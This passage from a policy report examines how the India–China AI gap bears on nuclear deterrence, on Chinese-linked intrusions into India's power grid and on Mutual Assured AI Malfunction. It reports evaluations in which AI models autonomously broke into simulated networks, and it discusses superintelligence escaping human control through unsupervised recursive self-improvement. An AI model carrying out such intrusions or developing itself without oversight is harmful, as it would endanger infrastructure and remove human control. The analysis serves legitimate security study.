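The reassurance depends on launchers failing independently of one another, which may not be true of real forces. Launchers may share a communications network, a model of radio, a few garrisons or a bridge they all must cross. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an enemy has compromised the one network that carries launch orders, so that no surviving crew would receive them. The average number of usable launchers falls only from 17 to 16, but the chance that India cannot retaliate at all rises from 3 in a billion to about 1 in 20.

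If a shared weakness in the network revealed every launcher's position but orders still got through, *q* would rise to 1. With *k* at 0.8, 12 launchers would still survive on average. Losing the ability to send orders is much worse than losing secrecy, so India needs a second way to reach its crews more than it needs another ten launchers.

A submarine puts many missiles in one place. If India has one submarine on patrol, with *q* at 0.3 and *k* at 0.8, it has a 24% chance of losing every missile at sea. If it has three on patrol and the losses are independent, the chance is 1.4%.

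### India's answers

India has started to store some missiles in canisters, sealed tubes that protect them on the road and let crews fire them quickly. India's World describes a video of a 2015 test of the Agni-V missile in which the seal stayed intact until launch. That suggests a missile ready for war would already have its warhead inside, since the crew would not fit one in the field. The shorter preparation time gives an attacker less chance to find the launcher, but it also removes a delay in which leaders could notice a mistake.

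Submarines make it even harder to keep warheads separate from missiles, because a crew cannot surface in a crisis to assemble its weapons. India reportedly commissioned its third missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, on 3 April 2026. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) calls three submarines a crucial threshold for keeping one at sea at all times, since the others will often be in port for repairs or training. SIPRI expects a fourth in 2027.

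Kristensen and Korda think India may already have put warheads on one submarine for occasional patrols, and IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* gives the number as 12. Those patrols may do little to deter China yet. INS Arihant, the oldest of the three submarines, carries the short-range K-15 missile, which cannot reach China's large cities from the Bay of Bengal. The newer K-4 has a range of about 3,500 kilometres, so a submarine would have to be near the northern end of the bay to reach Beijing, and searchers would have a smaller area to cover there. It could threaten Chengdu or Chongqing from much farther south.

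India is also building more warheads and learning to put several on one missile, which it tested on the Agni-V in March 2024. With three warheads each, the 17 surviving missiles in the example would carry about 50. But China would then destroy three warheads with each launcher it hit, so putting several on a missile helps India more against missile defences than against having its launchers found.

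These changes are mainly a response to China, according to South Asian Voices (2026), but they alarm Pakistan, which cannot assume that India would use its warheads only against China. Chinese surveillance could therefore worsen India's nuclear rivalry with Pakistan, which is more dangerous than its rivalry with China.

### Human control of nuclear use

China's position on AI and nuclear weapons has become less specific. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, in a white paper on arms control, China returned to older wording, that "relevant weapons systems" should be under human control. Saalman sees this as a sign that the policy could change. It may also be ordinary diplomatic caution, since the white paper did not withdraw the 2024 statement.

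India has said less. Its 2003 doctrine allows only the Political Council to authorise nuclear use, which implies human control, but the doctrine was not written with AI in mind. At United Nations talks in May 2025, India called human judgement essential in the use of autonomous weapons but did not address nuclear weapons. Saalman reports that Indian envoys refused to discuss the link between AI and nuclear weapons, although the interviews cited for this took place in 2018.

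In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, and India and China were among the 44 countries that abstained. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says China's reasons resembled those of the Western nuclear powers, which complained that the text ignored the benefits of AI. The abstentions are therefore poor evidence that either country wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not binding, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that governments still do not agree on what human control means.

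Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear forces now use AI mostly for supporting work, such as predicting which parts will fail. The more immediate danger is that a human decides whether to launch using bad information from software. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they landed. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would hit it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. Reports did not say whether the unit's missiles were nuclear. A leader with only a few minutes to decide would legally be in control but would have little time to question a false alarm.

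Better software could also prevent false alarms. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information when they do not trust each other. That could help in an India–China crisis by showing, for example, that a missile unit had left its base for a routine exercise.

### Fear before capability

In the same Tsinghua report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argue that AI tracking could be destabilising before it works well. As Saalman summarises their argument, AI only has to make a country doubt that its weapons would survive, even if a disarming strike remains impossible. Leaders would then feel more pressure to strike first in a crisis, or would build more dangerous weapons in peacetime. Chen and Zhu were writing about Chinese and Russian fears of the United States, but India could have the same fears about China.

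The survival formula illustrates how many extra launchers such fear could lead India to build. Suppose the true value of *q* is 0.3, but Indian planners, who cannot see inside the PLA's computers, assume it is 0.9. With 60 launchers, 46 would actually survive, but the planners would think they needed 163 to be confident of that many survivors. China and Pakistan would see the new launchers without knowing that a mistaken estimate had led India to build them.

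A crisis would leave less time to correct the mistake. India might send its launchers out of their garrisons early, put warheads on more missiles and order submarines to sea. These would be sensible precautions, but Chinese satellites would detect some of them, and Chinese officers might take them for preparations to attack. China could respond by raising the alert level of its own forces, which would seem to confirm India's fears.

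Sceptics rightly reply that software cannot find a launcher that no sensor has detected. Kristensen and colleagues argue that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating, because China can hide its launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas. They see no need for China to keep missiles on alert in peacetime, since a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension. India has a much smaller force, but it too has mountains, tunnels and a long coast.

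The country hiding its forces can also use AI. Chen and Zhu list attacks on the enemy's sensors, inputs designed to fool its software, and ordinary deception. Decoys are probably the cheapest of these. If India added 60 dummy launchers that Chinese software could not tell from the real ones, and China had enough missiles in range to attack only 60 targets, about half of those missiles would go to dummies. A new algorithm might learn to recognise the dummies, but India could change them, and China could not test the algorithm against the real force until a war began.

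The sceptics are more convincing when they dismiss a deliberate Chinese attack than when they dismiss India's fear of one. China would be reckless to try to disarm India even if it could find nine in ten of its launchers, and it has no quarrel with India worth losing a city over. But Indian planners have to prepare for capabilities they can't measure, and some of their precautions are themselves risky.

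### A mostly irrelevant gap, with one provocative effect

The AI gap does not currently affect whether China would start a nuclear war with India. Too many Indian weapons would probably survive a Chinese strike, and China's conventional advantages on the border give it little reason to take the risk. China has even less to fear from Indian AI, because India has neither the satellites nor the missiles to threaten an arsenal of 620 warheads spread across a much larger country.

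China's lead over India in AI is mildly provocative because fear of better tracking gives India another reason to keep more warheads ready for use. India would probably have built submarines and canister-launched missiles without any Chinese progress in AI, since ordinary satellites and accurate missiles already threatened its fixed bases. A submarine that can stay hidden should make Indian leaders less anxious to fire early. Putting more armed missiles on trucks would reassure them less and create more chances for an accident or an unauthorised launch.

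The danger would be greatest in a large conventional war, when China was already using software to search Indian roads for guns, air-defence launchers and conventional missiles. The same search could find nuclear missiles, and an Indian commander who lost some of them would not know whether China had meant to hit them. The two governments could reduce that risk by agreeing to keep nuclear-capable missiles away from the border and from conventional units. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them, but India and China have no such agreement.

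## Cyberattack, sabotage and great-power AI deterrence

Hackers can damage a country's power supply without crossing its border, and groups linked to China appear to have been breaking into Indian electricity companies since at least 2020. By late 2026, AI models could carry out much of this kind of intrusion by themselves. Some American strategists think the threat of sabotage could stop governments from racing to build the most powerful AI.

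### Intrusions into the Indian power grid

In India, control rooms called regional and state load despatch centres match the electricity that power stations generate to what customers use. If the two differ too much, equipment shuts off automatically to prevent damage, and a blackout can spread.

Recorded Future's *China-Linked Group RedEcho Targets the Indian Power Sector Amid Heightened Border Tensions* (2021) lists ten Indian power organisations as suspected victims of a group it calls RedEcho. They include four of the five regional centres, two state centres and a coal-fired power station. The report also lists two seaports. Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about hackers, traced internet traffic between these organisations and servers that controlled ShadowPad, a program that gives an intruder hidden access to a computer. At least five Chinese groups were using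 ShadowPad at the time.

Traffic like this suggests that a computer inside the organisation is infected. It doesn't show whether the intruders got from office computers to the machines that operate the grid. Recorded Future reasoned that such places hold few commercial secrets, so the intruders were more likely pre-positioning, which means gaining access in advance in case Beijing later wants to send a warning or cause damage.

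The company saw a steep rise in this activity from mid-2020, which fits the timing of the border crisis. But in July 2019 someone had registered a web address imitating that of NTPC, a large Indian power company, and one of RedEcho's servers was running that September. Some of the preparation therefore seems to have come before the Galwan clash.

RedEcho abandoned its servers after the report, but the intrusions continued. Recorded Future's *Continued Targeting of Indian Power Grid Assets by Chinese State-Sponsored Activity Group* described likely break-ins at at least seven state load despatch centres in northern India, close to the disputed border in Ladakh. RedEcho had previously targeted only one of them. The hackers probably ran their operation through hijacked security cameras and video recorders, and they also got into a national emergency response system. The two armies' partial disengagement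 in February 2021 did not end the hacking.

On 7 April 2022, China denied any connection to the second campaign, according to The Record's *Suspected China-backed hackers target 7 Indian electricity grid centers* (2022). Its foreign ministry had also rejected the 2021 report, saying it was irresponsible to accuse anyone without enough evidence. The Hindu's *Chinese hackers target power grid near Ladakh* reports that the Indian government confirmed only two attempts near Ladakh and said both had failed. Seven intrusions and two failed attempts may both be right if Indian officials counted only attempts to disrupt supply, since an intruder seeking access for later use can succeed without causing an outage.

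India probably spies on China in the same way. Recorded Future also saw Sidewinder, a suspected Indian state group, target Chinese military and government bodies in 2020. Unlike a substation, these are ordinary targets for spies.

### The Mumbai blackout

On 12 October 2020, four months after the Galwan clash, Mumbai lost power. Indian officials gave conflicting explanations, according to Firstpost's *How China-linked group RedEcho is targeting India's power grid*. The energy minister of Maharashtra, Mumbai's state, suspected sabotage because the city's network had separated from the wider grid when it shouldn't have. The state's home minister cited a preliminary police report that attributed the outage to a cyberattack. The national power minister suggested human error.

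The New York Times then raised the possibility that the blackout had been a message from Beijing, according to ThePrint's *China used hackers to target India’s power grid amid border tensions*. Recorded Future called the alleged link "unsubstantiated" in its report and said it had no evidence that RedEcho had caused any blackout, according to TechTarget's *Chinese threat group 'RedEcho' targeting Indian power grid*.

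Human error remains the safer explanation for the Mumbai blackout, since nobody has published technical evidence of an attack. If Beijing did intend it as a warning, it was a poor one, because a threat won't deter a target that can mistake it for poor maintenance. Mistaking an accident for an attack is more dangerous. Indian ministers still disagreed about the cause months later, and if Mumbai had lost power on the night of the Galwan clash, the cabinet would have had only hours to decide whether China was responsible.

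### What AI changes

An intruder has to find a way in, steal passwords and move from one computer to the next until they reach the one they want. Skilled people used to do most of this by hand, which limited how many targets they could attack at once.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can get on their own when attacking simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route through it.

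The institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke through it without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs.

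A real power company might be a harder target. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the testers had turned off the safeguards that restrict public users. Still, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither solved any at the top level. OpenAI had said before the release that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. AISI says its result supports the rating.

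Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were issuing patches at record rates by September, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The article's main source, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, nevertheless expects attackers to gain more. An attacker's software can detect at once whether a break-in has worked, so it can keep trying unattended. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause an outage, so a person has to approve each change. This slows grid operators more than most defenders, because they can't restart control-room systems whenever they like.

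A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. If the operator takes *D* days to install it and an attacker takes *A* days to build a working attack, the operator is exposed for

*D* − *A* days.

Suppose a utility needs 45 days to patch a flaw and an attacker used to need 30 days to exploit it. The utility was exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure rises to 44 days. If the utility uses AI to test patches and installs them in 22 days, it is exposed for 21 days. That is longer than before either side had AI, but less than half the 44 days it would face without AI.

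### Which models each country can use

Indian companies can buy access to the leading American models with safeguards on. Versions with fewer restrictions go to selected partners, and India reportedly had access to one, Mythos Preview, by June 2026. That access depends on the US government, as the 12 June order showed. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

China has its own models, which are somewhat weaker on public evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports July tests of a model from Moonshot AI. In The Last Ones, a 32-step test attack on a network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did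 so 20 times on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models, both of them Chinese, trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the Chinese models could handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the best American models can handle. If the lag holds, a match for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, will be available for anyone to download between March and June 2027. AISI warns that the lag may not hold, because the latest American jumps have been unusually large.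 The Chinese government may also have better, unpublished models.

China has roughly 40 times the computing power of the IndiaAI Mission, but this matters little in cyber conflict. One full attempt at The Last Ones with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, so either country could afford thousands. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a model, Indian defenders get it on the same day as Chinese hackers. For now, an Indian utility with access to the best American models may have better tools for finding software flaws than any China has released.

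India's disadvantage is more likely to be in people and time. Chinese groups may have spent years learning how Indian load despatch centres work, and India has to fix thousands of systems while an attacker needs to break into only a few. Indian utilities could narrow the gap now by using an open-weight model to look for flaws in their own software, which they could do without anyone's permission.

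### A power cut during a border crisis

Army posts in Ladakh have generators, so they would keep power during a blackout in northern India. But the blackout would slow trains and telephone networks behind them and put pressure on the government. The threat of more blackouts could make India more reluctant to retaliate, which would lower C, the cost China expects in the report's earlier test for using force.

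Cyberattacks have been an unreliable way to cause a blackout on a chosen night, because a defender may find the intruder first. Suppose a Chinese planner wants at least four of the seven northern centres to fail on the same night, and each attack has an independent 30% chance of working. The plan would succeed about 13% of the time. If AI raised each attack's chance to 60%, the plan would succeed about 71% of the time, and a commander might then time a seizure of territory around the blackout instead of treating it as a bonus.

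The gap is therefore provocative to the extent that Chinese hackers gain from AI sooner than Indian grid operators do. Today it is only mildly provocative, because India could also use cheap models to attack Chinese companies, and because losing four control rooms need not cause a blackout if staff can run the grid by telephone. A blackout would also make a seizure of territory harder to contain, since it would turn a dispute over one ridge into an attack on millions of people.

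India and China have accepted a United Nations norm against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The norm doesn't forbid intrusions that only gather information, and none of the two countries' border agreements covers computer networks.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, proposes a larger role for sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI.

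The paper argues that states would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, before it succeeded. A rival that alone controlled superintelligence might design weapons that nobody could counter and even escape nuclear retaliation, while one that built it and lost control of it would endanger everyone. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start such a project.

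The trigger is a state's bid for sole dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the clearest example, an "intelligence recursion" in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation without people. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Ordinary research in which AI helps human scientists does not count as a recursion.

Escalation would begin with spying on the project. Covert sabotage might then spoil training runs, and open cyberattacks could follow. The last step would be physically destroying the data centres. Under the paper's proposals, states would describe these steps to one another in advance, agree on ways to verify how their data centres are being used, and build the largest ones away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

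Whether this deters can be put in one line. Suppose a state gets *D* if its bid for dominance succeeds, *M* if a rival wrecks the project, and *R* if it holds back. A rival notices and stops the bid with probability *q*. The bid is worth making if

(1 − *q*)*D* + *qM* > *R*.

MAIM thus needs a high *q*, meaning that rivals can detect a bid in time and reach it. It also needs *R* to be well above *M*, so that a state that holds back ends up better off than one whose project is wrecked.

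### The critics and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) dispute the second condition in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that a state which stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed by a rival, so *M* equals *R* in the inequality. If *D* is 100 and *M* and *R* are both 20, a bid with a 90% chance of failure is still worth 28, more than the 20 from holding back.

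Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would apply only to the riskiest methods, such as recursion. A state that gave those up could keep the rest of its AI industry. If that raises *R* to 40, the same bid is no longer worth making. They add that a state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. The reply holds in theory, but only if the rival can distinguish recursion from ordinary research.

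Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) doubts that states can reliably judge a rival's AI progress, because chips and data centres are easy to count but may be poor guides to it. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 because better methods had made up for modest hardware. A state that stockpiled chips for a national cloud service might also be attacked by a rival that took the stockpile as a sign of approaching superintelligence. Work spread over many laboratories is even harder to follow, and a spy sent to measure a rival's progress looks just like one sent to steal its technology.

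Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but say they come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since governments were spying on one another's laboratories before the MAIM paper appeared. But a government that has already prepared its sabotage can act faster on a false alarm. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would be too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give months to years.

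The deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* also depends on data centres remaining fairly easy to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. It will be hard to ask this of companies when a model can break into a well-secured network for $168, because the protection that keeps out criminals also keeps out foreign governments.

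They also point to the American power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down even though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. The Indian grid is a less reassuring example, because Chinese-linked hackers have gotten into it, even if something has discouraged China from shutting it down.

Some of the critics would rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and reassurance, along with resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry tough enough to withstand an attack, so that a rival would gain less from striking first. India could afford some of this resilience, but hardly the means to sabotage a superpower.

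### Would India's programme alarm anyone?

Hendrycks and Khoja, like Arnold, write about the United States and China, and occasionally Russia, but never mention India. MAIM's implications for India therefore have to be inferred from the size and ownership of India's AI industry.

At its present size, India's programme should not alarm Beijing or Washington. The Mission's onboarded chips have about 3% of the computing power of Colossus 2, a single American data centre, and ten times as many would still have less than a third. Sarvam's models are far from the frontier, the Indian government's economists advise against trying to reach it, and India has announced nothing resembling recursive AI self-improvement.

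More subsidised GPUs wouldn't change this for years. An Indian laboratory could attract attention sooner if it obtained the parameters of a frontier model or found a much more efficient way to train one. A more efficient training method would be hard to detect from outside, as Arnold argues, so rivals might learn of it late and overreact. India has few researchers who could find such a method, but a fairly small team developed DeepSeek's R1.

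Washington would have little reason to sabotage an Indian project because it could withhold chips or suspend access to a model, which would be slower than a cyberattack but far less dangerous. Beijing has no such control over India's supply of chips and models, apart from open-weight ones, so it would have fewer peaceful ways to stop an Indian project if it ever wanted to.

### Could India threaten China's projects?

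India could probably get into some Chinese AI companies' networks. Sidewinder's activity in 2020 suggests that India already has hackers who know Chinese targets, and cheap AI models would help them. Spoiling a training run is harder than stealing files, because the company would keep saved copies of the model and restart from the last good one. The hackers would need either to stay inside the network for months or to make changes too subtle to notice.

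India could hardly attack China's AI data centres physically. Huawei's data centre at Horinger is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Indian territory, well beyond the range of India's BrahMos missiles. The Indian missiles with enough range are built to carry nuclear warheads, and China could not tell whether one was carrying a nuclear warhead until it landed. Chinese companies also have other sites and rent many more chips abroad.

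An Indian threat of sabotage would add little to America's. If the United States had an 80% chance of stopping a Chinese bid for AI dominance, and India independently had a 10% chance, their combined chance would be 82%. India would be risking Chinese retaliation against its power grid or along the Line of Actual Control for a gain of two percentage points. It makes more sense for India to leave the threats to the United States and perhaps share what it learns about Chinese laboratories.

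India could still lose a great deal if a Chinese bid for superintelligence succeeded. Superintelligence that could defeat American nuclear retaliation could more easily defeat India's. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing from them. The expected shift in power would be large enough to meet the condition for preventive war set out earlier in this report. But a war in the Himalayas would not stop a training run in Inner Mongolia, so fear of that shift gives India no reason to attack across the LAC.

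### American data centres on Indian soil

Google's planned campus near Visakhapatnam could change India's position more than anything the IndiaAI Mission does. At full size, it could hold enough chips to train a frontier model. If Google used it for that, Beijing would regard the campus as part of the American AI programme, on Indian territory.

American ownership of the campus offers India some protection. An attack would hit one of America's most important companies, and the United States might respond even though it would not do so for an Indian start-up. China would also know that the chips do not belong to the Indian army.

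But the campus might be a more tempting target than one in Tennessee. India has no defence treaty with the United States, so an attack there would carry less risk of war between China and America. Attackers might also go through the power supply. The Southern Regional Load Despatch Centre, which balances electricity in the region that includes Visakhapatnam, was among RedEcho's suspected victims in 2020. Nobody has suggested a link to AI, and Google had not yet announced its plans. A short power cut would do limited harm to a training run because of backup generators and saved copies of the model, but the surrounding homes and hospitals might have less protection.

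The location also makes the last step of escalation, a missile strike on the data centre, more dangerous. Visakhapatnam is a port of about two million people, the headquarters of India's eastern fleet and the place where India builds its nuclear submarines. India could mistake a missile aimed at the data centre for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends remote sites to avoid killing civilians, and here the risk of a nuclear misunderstanding is an equally good reason to choose one.

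India can reduce these risks before the campus is finished. It could ask Google what kind of work the site will do, and treat the largest training runs differently from services for ordinary customers, which a saboteur under MAIM would have little interest in attacking. Separate power arrangements would keep an attack on the campus from spreading to the city. If India wants the largest training runs on its soil, it should also ask Washington in advance what the United States would do if China attacked them.

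For now, the AI gap between India and China does not matter for MAIM, because India is too far behind for the United States or China to fear its projects and too weak to threaten theirs. Closing the gap would not necessarily make India safer, because a frontier project of its own would make it a possible target. Hosting an American project could make it one much sooner.
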